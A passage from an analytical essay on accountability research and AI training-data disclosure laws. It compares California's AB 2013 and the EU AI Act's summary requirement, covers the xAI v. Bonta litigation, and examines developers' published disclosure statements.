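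Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, then re-examined Los Angeles with better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the county introduced the cards. Suppose a county normally has 100 admissions a year and an outbreak raises this to 125. When the outbreak ends, admissions fall by 20% even if nothing else changes, and any policy that began in between will appear to have worked.

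To check this, they applied the original method to other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. They found the same "effect" there, which should not have appeared if the cards were the cause. This is a convincing objection to the claim about illness. It does not prove that the cards had no effect on restaurants, but higher inspection scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens if inspectors grade generously.

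The effect of disclosure also depends on whether its audience acts on the information. Dunning and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, coordinated seven randomised trials in six countries that gave voters information about politicians. On average, the campaigns had no detectable effect on how people voted. Unlike most readers of a training-data summary, these voters could directly punish the people they were reading about.

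### From a participant to a company

The hygiene grades are closer to training-data disclosure than the laboratory studies are, but restaurants answer to an inspector who enters the kitchen, applies a common standard and can close the business. The card summarises that inspector's judgement, whereas a developer describing its data on its website gives the public its own account. Even if the cards had cut illness by 20%, that would not show that a self-written summary has a similar effect.

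The experiments mostly concern individuals. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports that 83% of the studies took place in a laboratory and 73% used students. It also notes that an organisation's annual report is far removed from the accountability of a person who decides a single case. In a large company, engineers may choose the data while lawyers and communications staff write the summary. The engineers might never expect anyone to ask them about it, and then the mechanism that the experiments tested would not operate.

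Timing is also a problem, because a summary describes choices the developer has already made, and Tetlock's theory predicts defensiveness in that situation. A permanent disclosure law could still improve the next model, because its developers would know before choosing the data that they would have to describe it. But they would also know the template, and might collect the data that is easiest to describe.

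Participants in experiments also risk little by being honest. They usually face no more than a low score, a smaller payment or some embarrassment in front of a researcher, whereas a developer that is candid can be sued. Experiments on recalling evidence or sharing points cannot show how companies balance the value of careful records against that risk.

A company may also have to answer to forums that want different things. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, gave 270 Dutch regulators realistic fictional cases. Whether the regulators sought help or put off the decision depended more on conflict between the forums' demands than on the number of forums. A developer may respond with delay when a novelist wants a full list of books and a supplier's contract requires secrecy.

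The experiments are more useful for designing accountability inside a company. A data team that expects, before it settles on its sources, that an informed reviewer will question it face to face is in roughly the situation where people reason best. To test whether public disclosure changes what whole companies do, researchers would have to compare developers covered by a disclosure law with similar developers that are not. That will be difficult because there are few large developers and most sell in the same markets.

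## Surveys of accountability in practice

Researchers can also study accountability by asking people in existing working relationships how much they report, what they discuss and what happens afterwards. Questionnaires can cover relationships that last for years, though they cannot establish cause and effect as experiments can. In *The Accountability Cube*, Brandsma and Schillemans (2013) wrote that scholars knew remarkably little about how accountability works in practice. They said most of the literature either looked for the best definition of accountability or used game theory to show what happens when one side knows more than the other. They proposed a way to measure how intense an accountability relationship is and tried it on Dutch and Danish civil servants who contribute to European decisions.

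### The Accountability Cube

The cube has one dimension for each phase: information, discussion and consequences. A relationship can score low or high on each, so the cube has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners. Here they are, with invented examples of a regulator and an AI developer:

| Information | Discussion | Consequences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The regulator hears nothing, asks nothing and has no powers |
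| High | Low | Low | The developer sends full reports to an office that ignores them and has no powers |
| Low | High | Low | They meet often, but the regulator has few facts and no powers |
| High | High | Low | The regulator knows the data well and presses the developer about it, but cannot act |
| Low | Low | High | The regulator could impose a large fine but knows little and asks little |
| High | Low | High | Full reports reach a powerful regulator, which never raises them with the developer |
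| Low | High | High | The regulator asks hard questions and could impose a fine, but has no records to check the answers against |
| High | High | High | The regulator has the records, questions the developer about them and can act |

A researcher places a relationship in the cube by asking several questions about each phase and turning the answers into three scores. For example, a manager might answer on a scale from 1 (very often) to 5 (never). She gives 1, 2 and 3 to questions about receiving information, 4 and 5 to questions about discussing it, and 2 and 2 to questions about rewarding or correcting staff. Her averages are 2, 4.5 and 2. Subtracting each average from 5 and dividing by 4 gives scores between 0 and 1, here 0.75, 0.125 and 0.75. If 0.5 separates low from high, the relationship belongs in the corner with high information, low discussion and high consequences.

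The average of her three scores is 0.54, which looks like middling accountability. Their product, the kind of index Lindberg described as making every attribute necessary, is 0.07, which looks like almost none. Her position in the cube shows that discussion is the weak point, which neither number does. The exact position is also more informative than the corner, since two managers who score 0.48 and 0.52 on discussion fall in different corners despite being almost alike.

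However, on questions about frequency, a friendly weekly chat scores higher than one searching interview a year, even though the interview may do more to hold someone to account.

### Silent superiors in EU committees

The Dutch and Danish civil servants sat on the committees that help the European Commission, the EU's executive, to write detailed rules. EU officials call this system comitology. According to Brandsma's *Controlling Comitology*, about 220 committees vote between 2,000 and 2,500 times a year, on subjects such as which airlines to blacklist, the size of tomatoes and the safety of toys. The members are specialists from national ministries. Brandsma reprints a 2005 newspaper profile of one member, Corné Van Alphen, a Dutch adviser on rural development who took an early train to Brussels and helped to approve every proposal before lunch. Asked whether the members had much power,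 he first said no, then reflected that thousands of such decisions add up.

The member states set up the committees in the 1960s to control the Commission, but outsiders find it hard to monitor the committees. Meetings are private, and the minutes are often uninformative or incomprehensible to outsiders. Much of the evidence suggests that members look for the best technical solution more than they press their own country's interest. Van Alphen's superior at the ministry is one of the few people who can ask him what he agreed to and why.

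*Accounting for input in comitology committees: An uncomfortable silence* (Brandsma 2010) examines whether such superiors do ask. Brandsma sent questionnaires to all the Dutch and Danish committee members and their immediate superiors, interviewed 28 of them and observed five meetings in Brussels. The superiors could generally reward or sanction their staff, but they did not actively process information about the committees and seldom discussed what their staff had done there.

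The superiors mostly relied on the information they received. How much they received depended on how expert they and the committee member were, and on how much autonomy they allowed. They also had heavy workloads and read selectively. When a committee member wrote nothing about a meeting, the two were less likely to discuss it afterwards. The initiative therefore lay with the committee member, who was the one supposed to be answering. *Accountability deficits in European 'Comitology' decision-making* (Brandsma 2007), an earlier paper on the committees, notes that some definitions of accountability focus on "giving account" and others on "holding to account". By the second kind of definition, many of these superiors did little to hold committee members accountable.

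The superiors may have kept quiet because they trusted their experts, which would be sensible for busy managers. But a superior can make that choice only if she knows roughly what happened in Brussels. Without a report, she cannot tell a routine vote from one she would have wanted to stop.

The finding about discussion is probably more reliable than the one about sanctions. Managers have little reason to exaggerate how rarely they talk to their staff, but they may like to think they can control them. The questionnaire asked how often managers used various means of showing staff that they were very pleased or dissatisfied with their work. A manager who praises everyone at the annual review could answer "often" without having judged anything that happened in a committee. Brandsma tried to prevent this by first asking about reports and discussions of committee meetings, so that managers would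 have those meetings in mind.

### Whether one phase leads to the next

These results partly fit Kun's chain, in which information leads to discussion and discussion to a judgement. Written reports made discussion more likely, so better information should produce more questions. The results give less support to the hope that a strong sanction will lead to the other phases. Most superiors could reward or punish their staff in some way, while information and discussion varied much more between relationships, so the power to sanction cannot explain much of that variation.

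Much research on accountability starts from the opposite worry, that agents will drift away from what their principals want. Schillemans and Busuioc (2015), in *Predicting Public Sector Accountability*, argue that a series of findings shows the limits of principal-agent theory as a guide to how accountability develops. The article's subtitle proposes a move "From Agency Drift to Forum Drift", and "forum drift" is a good name for what happened in the Dutch and Danish ministries.

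Conflict seems to make forums more attentive. Schillemans et al. (2021) studied the chief executives of public agencies and their political principals, and found that conflict over accountability was associated with more contact, more information processing on both sides and more controlling behaviour by the principals. The direction of cause is unclear, since closer scrutiny can also lead to conflict. Still, the finding suggests that a quiet relationship may become active once something goes wrong, which a survey taken in calm years would miss.

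National habits also affect accountability. Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2022), in *Public sector accountability styles in Europe*, asked the heads of public agencies in four countries to whom they answered on policy and how the three phases worked with their parent ministry. The researchers expected more reporting, more debate and more likely sanctions in countries with strong, interventionist states. State strength and centralisation explained some of the differences, and national history explained others. Norway and the UK both had centralised accountability, but the British version required much more time and effort from agencies. Swiss agencies had only limited accountability to their ministries, while Dutch agencies answered informally to a broad range of bodies. All four arrangements could satisfy the same definition, so the definition alone does not predict how accountability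 will work.

### Interest groups and their members

Fraussen, Albareda and colleagues (2021), in *A matter of information, discussion and consequences?*, measured the phases of accountability in organisations that try to influence EU policy, such as industry federations and environmental networks. The leadership is the actor and the members are the forum. The data came from a 2015 survey of 2,028 groups, of which 738 responded. Fraussen and colleagues kept 410 of these, 211 business and professional groups and 199 citizen groups, all with mainly organisations as members.

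| Phase | What staff reported about their group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information | How often it contacted journalists, joined media debates and published position papers or research | 27% did these things at least once every three months |
| Discussion | Whether members helped to decide policy positions and lobbying strategy | 46% did not involve members in either; in 19% members decided both by consensus |
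| Consequences | Whether members had a say in four matters of internal governance, such as choosing leaders | In 14% members had no say; in 9% they had a say in all four |

The three scores were only loosely related. The highest correlation, between discussion and consequences, was below 0.4, so each score accounted for less than 16% (0.4²) of the variation in the other. Random errors in the answers would weaken any correlation, so the true links may be somewhat stronger.

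Business groups scored 0.77 points higher than citizen groups on the five-point discussion scale and 0.42 points higher on consequences, but 0.27 points lower on information. These estimates control for age, staff numbers, EU funding and access to officials. Groups with more staff scored higher on information and slightly lower on consequences. EU funding made no significant difference to any of the three scores, although EU institutions have long urged interest groups to be accountable to their members.

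Citizen groups therefore tended to tell the public more but give their own members less say. This is evidence against treating publication as a sign of accountability, but the survey probably overstates the contrast. The information questions were about publicity, and a group could keep its members well informed by email without speaking to a journalist. Bovens would not count much of this publicity as an account. The discussion questions were about who makes decisions, and a leader can debate a policy thoroughly with members who have no vote. The groups' own policy staff also answered the survey, so the answers describe the relationship from the actor's side.

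These findings do not disprove the chain, which concerns whether information in a particular case leads to questions and then to a decision. The interest-group survey recorded standing arrangements, such as the right to dismiss a leader, which members may hold for decades without using. It shows that an organisation can have one of these arrangements without the others, so a law that secures information cannot be relied on to secure the right to question as well.

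### Who wants to know about AI systems

Surveys about AI have mostly measured what people want to know, rather than whether anyone answers to them. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products, and 56 who work on or advise on AI policy. Respondents rated the importance of 13 kinds of information or safeguard, including training-data information, and reported whether the AI tool they used offered each one.

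| Group | Average importance (0–100) | Reported as available | Current practice meets their needs very well | Know of or have used system cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 82 | 47% | 28% | 29% |
| Builders | 84 | 65% | 53% | 73% |
| Policymakers | 83 | 60% | 49% | 68% |

The three groups wanted nearly the same information but differed in what they thought they had. Smith and colleagues define the gap as the difference between importance and availability. Information about training data had one of the largest gaps in all three groups, and policymakers rated it significantly more important than the others did.

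The gap between importance and availability is a rough measure. If everyone rates a feature 4 out of 5, its importance becomes 75 out of 100. If 75% of people report having the feature, the gap is zero, even though a quarter of them lack something they consider very important. The availability figures also leave out people who were unsure, and 112 of the 400 respondents could not say whether their tool came with training-data information. If half of the other 288 had answered yes, the survey would report 50% availability, although only 36% of all respondents had answered yes.

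Reported availability can also differ from actual availability. Eighty percent of builders thought that privacy information was available, compared with 66% of users, although companies usually publish a privacy policy for everyone. Smith and colleagues interpret such differences as a sign of power, because technical people have the most influence over what developers disclose and in what form. They also mention a simpler explanation, that builders know where to look. Both may be true, and either way a summary of training data on a company's website could satisfy a law while remaining unknown to most users.

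### What people would do with the information

Respondents rated all 13 features highly, with averages between 3.97 and 4.75 out of 5, so the ratings do not distinguish well between what people need and what they would merely like. Making people choose was more informative. When Smith and colleagues described an everyday, low-stakes use of AI and let people pick three features, all groups most often chose the sources behind an answer, an explanation of it and an indication of the system's confidence. When the scenario was a health question, users picked usage limits far more often (44% against 12%). They seem to have wanted help deciding when to trust a chatbot and when to see a doctor.

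Training data matters more to someone choosing a model. The survey also asked builders to choose between AI models for a product, and the share who picked at least one governance item, a category that includes training-data information, audits and benchmarks, rose from 56% to 77%. No single item rose significantly, so the survey cannot show that training data in particular would have influenced their choice.

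The policymakers' scenario is the least informative about accountability. Policymakers had the strongest interest in training data, but their scenario did not require them to say what they would do with the information. They were asked to assess a chatbot's answer while preparing a policy briefing, not to decide whether a company had broken a rule. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this task may not have prompted the policymakers to think as regulators.

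A focus group with 20 of the users addressed the subject more directly. Participants mostly wanted to check whether answers were accurate and to learn what happened to the things they typed. Several thought that current regulation was too weak, and one asked about the companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" A document would have to name a forum with the power to act in order to answer that question.

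More information does not always improve judgement, even among experts. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which charts from popular tools for explaining how a model reaches its results often gave data scientists a false sense of security. They add that documentation may lack the information regulators need to enforce the law and can go out of date as a system changes. They conclude that no single standard of transparency will suit everyone. This is convincing for how information is presented, but a regulator comparing developers still needs the same basic facts from each.

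The sample also limits what the survey can establish. Smith and colleagues recruited users and builders mainly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and policymakers mainly through personal contacts and referrals. People who agree to a 20-minute survey about AI transparency may care about it more than most people do. Only 12 respondents lived in low- or lower-middle-income countries. The survey had no separate group for novelists, photographers or the workers who label data, although these people have some of the strongest reasons to ask about training data.

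### Asking developers and regulators

None of these surveys asked AI developers and regulators about each other, but researchers could use the cube to design one that does. They could ask a regulator's staff how often they received records beyond the public summary, asked follow-up questions, and ordered a correction or considered a penalty. The developer's data team could answer the same questions separately, much as Brandsma questioned both committee members and their superiors. If the company reported frequent discussion and the regulator reported none, the disagreement would be worth investigating. With so few large developers, researchers would have to examine each relationship in detail instead of relying on averages, and would struggle to keep the answers anonymous.

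Results from public bodies will not transfer directly to AI developers and their regulators. A ministry official and her superior share an employer, and interest-group leaders depend on their members, but an AI developer has no such tie to a regulator. It also has commercial and legal reasons to describe the relationship favourably. The ability to reward and punish may therefore be much rarer between a regulator and a company than between superiors and their subordinates. Overwork and lack of expertise, which explain superiors' silence, could easily be worse in an office that oversees datasets of trillions of tokens. A questionnaire is the right tool for finding out whether a regulator reads what it receives, but the regulator's formal powers are easier to establish from the law.

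## What training-data disclosure laws require

California and the European Union both require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The EU has a regulator that can demand more information and fine a developer that refuses, but California's law does not name anyone to read the summaries.

### California's AB 2013

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI, which produces new text, images, video or audio. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines developers to include people, companies, state and local government agencies, and anyone who substantially modifies a system. The law covers both free and paid systems released since 2022. Developers must publish training-data documentation before each release and before any update that materially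 changes a system's function or performance. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft in US airspace, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), it has no exemption for small companies or for models that anyone can download.

The developer must post the documentation on its website. The copy of the statute on FindLaw lists twelve items: the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, the number of data points, their types, whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it includes personal information, whether it includes aggregate consumer information, whether and why the developer cleaned or altered it, the period of collection, the dates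 of first use, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Several of these need only a yes or no, and the number of data points may be a range. In *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, the law firm Crowell could not tell whether "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough.

AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no enforcer. It would probably be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can sue businesses for unlawful practices. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the rule this way, according to Popular AI. Shen and colleagues put the maximum civil penalty at $2,500 per violation, but AB 2013 does not specify how to count violations. If a court counted each missing summary as one violation, a company missing 20 summaries would owe at most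 $50,000. If it counted every day or every Californian user, the total could be far larger.

A novelist could sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if she lost money because the developer failed to publish the required disclosure. Losing money because it copied her book would not be enough. If she won, the court could order the developer to publish the disclosure or to return what it had taken from her, but she could not collect a penalty.

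### The EU's Article 53(1)(d)

The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into products. A provider, under the Act, is a developer that puts a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, written to a template from the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from two other documentation duties but not from this one.

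Providers must use the template, which the Commission published in July 2025 after comments from 111 stakeholders. The European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* divides it into three parts: general information about the provider and model, a list of data sources, and a description of how the provider dealt with copyright and illegal content. Providers must name the large public datasets they used. For material licensed from rightsholders, they need only confirm that they have licences and state the kinds of content involved. They also list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content their crawlers collected. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

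A large provider that crawls two million domains must list 200,000 of them, while a small firm that crawls the same sites must list 1,000. The longer list would probably include a newspaper's website but not a novelist's small website, although her book might be in the data because someone else had posted it elsewhere.

Providers have had to publish the summary since 2 August 2025, though for models already on the market at that date they have until August 2027. Nobody could enforce the duty for the first year. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the Commission could investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that the Commission can request documents and access a model to evaluate it.

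The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Shen and colleagues cite Article 99, which has the same ceiling but covers other parts of the Act. The €15 million limit applies to providers with turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €200 million could therefore pay up to 7.5% of it, while one with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

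The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act. It can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or replying with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The EU arrangement therefore meets both Lindberg's definition of accountability and Bovens's stricter one. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its response.

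### The seven conditions

| Bovens's condition | California (AB 2013) | EU (Article 53(1)(d)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An actor and a forum | The developer, but no named forum; the attorney general or a court may become one | The provider and the European Commission |
| 2. An obligation | Yes | Yes |
| 3. To explain and justify | Mostly to describe; two items ask for the purpose of a choice | Mostly to describe; the Commission can ask for more |
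| 4. Its own conduct | In part, such as buying, cleaning and collecting data | In part, such as crawling and respecting copyright |
| 5. The forum can ask questions | Not under this law; the attorney general can subpoena records under general powers | Yes, but only the Commission |
| 6. The forum can judge | A court, if someone sues | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
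| 7. Possible consequences | A court order or up to $2,500 per violation | Orders to correct, or fines up to the Article 101 limits |

In California, developers disclose information to the public, but the deliberation phase begins only if the attorney general opens a case. Otherwise, a developer that publishes a vague summary may never be asked about it. The EU has all three phases, but they take place between the provider and the Commission, so the public gets transparency and has to rely on the Commission for deliberation and consequences.

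This affects rightsholders most. EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. Owners cannot independently inspect the data to see whether a developer respected an opt-out, and Kochetkov (2026) notes in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that the summary is their only routine source of information. He argues that its level of detail suits regulators better than the people who would act on it. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the AI Act, support his reading by stating that the AI Office should check whether a provider has met its obligations without assessing the training data work by work.

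### Levels of disclosure and the specification gap

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what the developer hands over:

| Level | What outsiders get | Required in the public summaries? |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, sources, processing, and whether there is copyrighted or personal data | Yes, in outline |
| 1b. Supply chain information | How the developer obtained the data, with licences, consent, vendors, contracts and the pay of data workers | In part; neither law asks about vendors or pay |
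| 2a. Membership access | An answer to whether a particular item is in the data | No |
| 2b. Subset access | Samples, or part of the data | No |
| 2c. Full access | All the data used for some stage of development | No |

Access to the entire dataset would supply every kind of information in the table except facts about the supply chain, such as how much the labellers earned. Those facts have to come from the developer's records or from the people involved, so the numbering isn't a scale on which each kind of information includes the ones below it.

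The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes developers disclose. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book needs membership access, which is a way to check whether a particular item is in the training data. A private person looking for their own details or a researcher looking for benchmark questions needs the same access. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it. An auditor checking whether the data represents a population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. For some purposes a description is enough. For example, a buyer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data can use a plain statement about it, provided the statement is true.

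Amendments to AB 2013 first expanded its disclosure requirements and then loosened them. The first version appeared in January 2024, and early amendments extended it to cover personal information and developers' changes to the data. After industry objections, a committee replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary". Later versions allowed ranges for the number of data points and added exemptions.

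The Senate also limited the bill to generative AI. In June 2024 it still applied to AI systems generally, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). The California Labor Federation had backed the bill because employers might use AI to judge job applicants and staff, and it wanted workers to know what data lay behind those decisions. A program that only scores applicants produces no text or images, so it would probably fall outside the law, and the Federation would have lost much of what it wanted.

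Opponents had complained about the words "but not limited to", which leave the list of required items open, but the statute still contains them.

### Nutrition labels and the enforcement gap

Supporters of training-data disclosure often compare it to the nutrition facts on food packaging. Shen and colleagues think the comparison is a warning. Nutrition labels became widespread in the United States after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a standard format in 1973. The FDA shares responsibility for them with the Department of Agriculture, which uses different definitions and procedures, and a third agency regulates advertising claims.

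In 1994 the FDA tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both food agencies later stopped using random sampling to verify labels, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues conclude that the government had in effect left verification to the food companies.

Private lawsuits have not filled the gap. Under federal law, competitors can sue over a misleading label, but consumers cannot. Shen and colleagues cite the juice maker POM Wonderful's suit against Coca-Cola as a success. POM did win a 2014 Supreme Court ruling that it could sue, but a jury later found for Coca-Cola.

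Someone with access only to a finished model cannot work out how many data points went into it or whether the developer had licences, whereas a food inspector can buy a packet and have it tested. Properly checking a training-data summary would therefore require records or the data itself, and staff who understand them. Shen and colleagues doubt that consumer-protection agencies have such staff. California also makes checking harder by not prescribing a format, so anyone comparing two developers must first work out whether they answered the same questions. The EU avoids this problem with its template.

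The enforcement gap is narrower in law in the EU, since the Commission has strong powers and can impose large fines. The food record is a reason to ask how often the Commission uses these powers, which it had held for only four months as of December 2026.

### The impact gap

A truthful, detailed summary of training data might still change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. They give three reasons for it, one of which is that readers may not understand the disclosure. American home-loan borrowers, for example, could face 50 different disclosure forms, and predatory lending continued. Another is that customers may have no alternative. Most developers train on as much of the web as they can, so someone who objects to that may find that every capable model was trained the same way.

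Companies may also comply with the rule without serving its purpose. When US law required food makers to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it because declaring too much was less risky than declaring too little. This left people with the allergy fewer foods to choose from. Similarly, a developer can state that its data "may" include copyrighted and personal material. The statement is probably true and protects the developer from a charge of concealment, but novelists cannot learn from it whether their work was used.

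To reduce the first problem, Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can interpret them for everyone else. This is sensible and would also help regulators, who could learn from a journalist's analysis which summaries to question. But without a right to request more information, these intermediaries can interpret only what the developer chose to publish.

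### xAI v. Bonta

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the law violated the Fifth Amendment by exposing trade secrets, and thus taking its property without compensation, and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. It also argued that the law was too vague.

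The trade-secret argument is that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to xAI's complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Even a partial list could help a rival. For example, if a developer found that an obscure archive of engineering reports made its model much better at physics, one line in a summary would let every competitor license the same archive.

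On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against the company during the case. He accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret. But xAI had not shown that its datasets or methods were especially sensitive compared with those of its competitors, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. He criticised its reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI could still show a judge what a summary would give away, since courts can receive confidential evidence under seal.

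The free-speech argument depends on how strictly the courts should examine the law. There are three candidates:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Few laws survive this.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which Bernal applied after finding that the summaries were probably commercial speech, the state needs a substantial interest and a rule that advances it without going much further than necessary.
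- Under the test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, the state can generally require a business to give factual and uncontroversial information about its product, if the burden is reasonable.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) argues for the *Zauderer* test and calls the summary equivalent to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supports relaxed review, because accurate product information helps people decide as consumers and citizens. xAI wants the courts to confine *Zauderer* to rules against deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. The Institute for Law & AI warns that such a limit could endanger ordinary financial disclosure rules and other AI transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

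California responds that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the statute requires developers to report only the sources and technical characteristics of the data, not bias. This makes the summary easier to defend as plain fact, but it weakens the claim that readers will learn much about bias from it. The specification gap is therefore also a legal weakness. A very general summary reveals few trade secrets but does little for the consumers whose interests justify the law, while a more useful one would come closer to revealing them.

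The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question was fair, because the law's list of required information is "not limited to" its twelve items. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The court is deciding only whether to grant xAI temporary relief. The main case is on hold in the district court, and the duty to publish still applies.

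This conflict is weaker in the EU because the Commission doesn't have to rely on the public summary. It can also ask a provider for details in confidence, and the Act protects trade secrets that the provider hands over. California's law relies on publication alone, so each extra detail that would help a regulator would also reach xAI's competitors.

### Contents without reasons

Will Orr raises a different objection to both laws in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), arguing that knowing what is in a dataset gives little insight into why it is there or how anyone could contest it. Outsiders do not know, for instance, how the large developers' crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Earlier research on crawlers found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions. A summary could truthfully list "publicly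 available web pages" without revealing these choices or their effects.

Orr also objects to the way documentation is usually written. People build datasets by trial and error but then describe the process as a neat series of steps, so readers cannot see that the builders could have decided differently. Hutchinson and colleagues proposed the implementation diary to prevent this.

By Bovens's definition, a list of sources alone is not an account, so Orr is right about the main point. He slightly understates California's requirements, since developers there must explain how the data serves the system's purpose and why they cleaned it. But a developer can meet both requirements with a sentence such as "we filter the data to improve quality", and people reading the website cannot ask what the developer removed.

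Publishing more reasons would not solve that problem. A company facing lawsuits over its data will have lawyers write any public explanation. Reasons become informative when someone can compare them with records made at the time and ask about the differences. The European Commission could do this by using its information requests to get internal documents about particular decisions, so the lack of reasons in the public summary matters less in the EU than in California.

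Not everyone needs reasons first. The developer's motives matter to the novelist only if her book is in the data. Orr is most persuasive about harms caused by many choices together rather than by any single item in the dataset, such as a model handling some languages badly.

### Lists of individual works

Some legislators want to make developers identify the copyrighted works they used, which neither law now does. Kochetkov examined 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents issued between 2019 and 2026, mostly from the EU and the United States, and none created a general duty to authors to acknowledge the use of their work in AI training.

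The European Parliament proposed the most demanding rule in a non-binding 2026 resolution, which called for an itemised list of the copyrighted content used to train a model and detailed records of crawling. California's AB 412, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used, but to disclose that information mainly on request. A copyright owner could ask whether a particular work had been used and sue if the developer failed to answer.

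Opponents reply that developers could not comply. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued against AB 412 that there is no complete register of copyrighted works to check the data against, and that the cost would fall hardest on small developers. The lack of a register is a strong objection to requiring a list of every copyrighted work, because a single web page may contain an article, a photograph and a reader's comment with three different owners, none of whom the developer can identify.

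The objection that disclosure is impractical is much weaker against a list of what the developer copied, regardless of who owns it. A dataset of ten trillion tokens, at 1,000 tokens a page, contains ten billion pages. At 100 characters per web address, the list would be about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Although it would be too long to read, anyone could search it. A developer that did not keep the addresses could not produce the list for old data, but it could start keeping them.

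Such a list would come close to revealing the full recipe that xAI wants to protect, so the trade-secret objection is more serious here than the practical one. A request system like AB 412's avoids most of this problem, because the developer would answer about one work at a time, to that work's owner, and a rival could not easily reconstruct the dataset from the answers.

The law would still have to define a match. Shen and colleagues describe membership in a dataset as a fuzzy concept. A search for identical wording would miss a translation of the novel or a badly scanned copy, and it might report a match for a review that quoted two paragraphs. A rule could set a minimum length of matching text and require developers to use methods that tolerate small changes. The search would still make some mistakes, but a novelist who now has no way to ask would be better off with a mostly reliable answer.

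AB 412's right to ask comes closer than any other measure in either jurisdiction to making developers answerable to the people whose work they use. But it covers only the factual question of whether a developer used a work. A developer that answers yes need not explain why it used the book or where it got the copy, and the novelist would have to go to court to learn either.

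## What developers have disclosed and whether it can be checked

The large developers have published statements under both laws. Most are vague, some are hard to reconcile with one another, and outsiders can check only part of their content.

### The California statements

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in five paragraphs. OpenAI says its datasets contain "trillions of tokens" and lists four kinds of source: public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says some of the data "may be protected by copyright" and some "may include personal information". The law requires developers to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and OpenAI answers that data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world".

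Google's statement is about as brief and covers everything from advertising to Pixel phones and Gemini, according to Shen and colleagues. Google is more definite in stating that some datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information. xAI also posted a statement while suing to block the law. Popular AI reports that xAI's statement names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

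Anthropic's statement is the longest of these, and Johnston compared it with the statute item by item in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*. The law asks for the number of data points, and Anthropic answered "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content". Johnston thinks this is too low by a factor of 10,000 to a million, since Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Anthropic referred readers to each model's documentation for the dates of collection, but Johnston found none in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also wrote that the data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which is true of any dataset.

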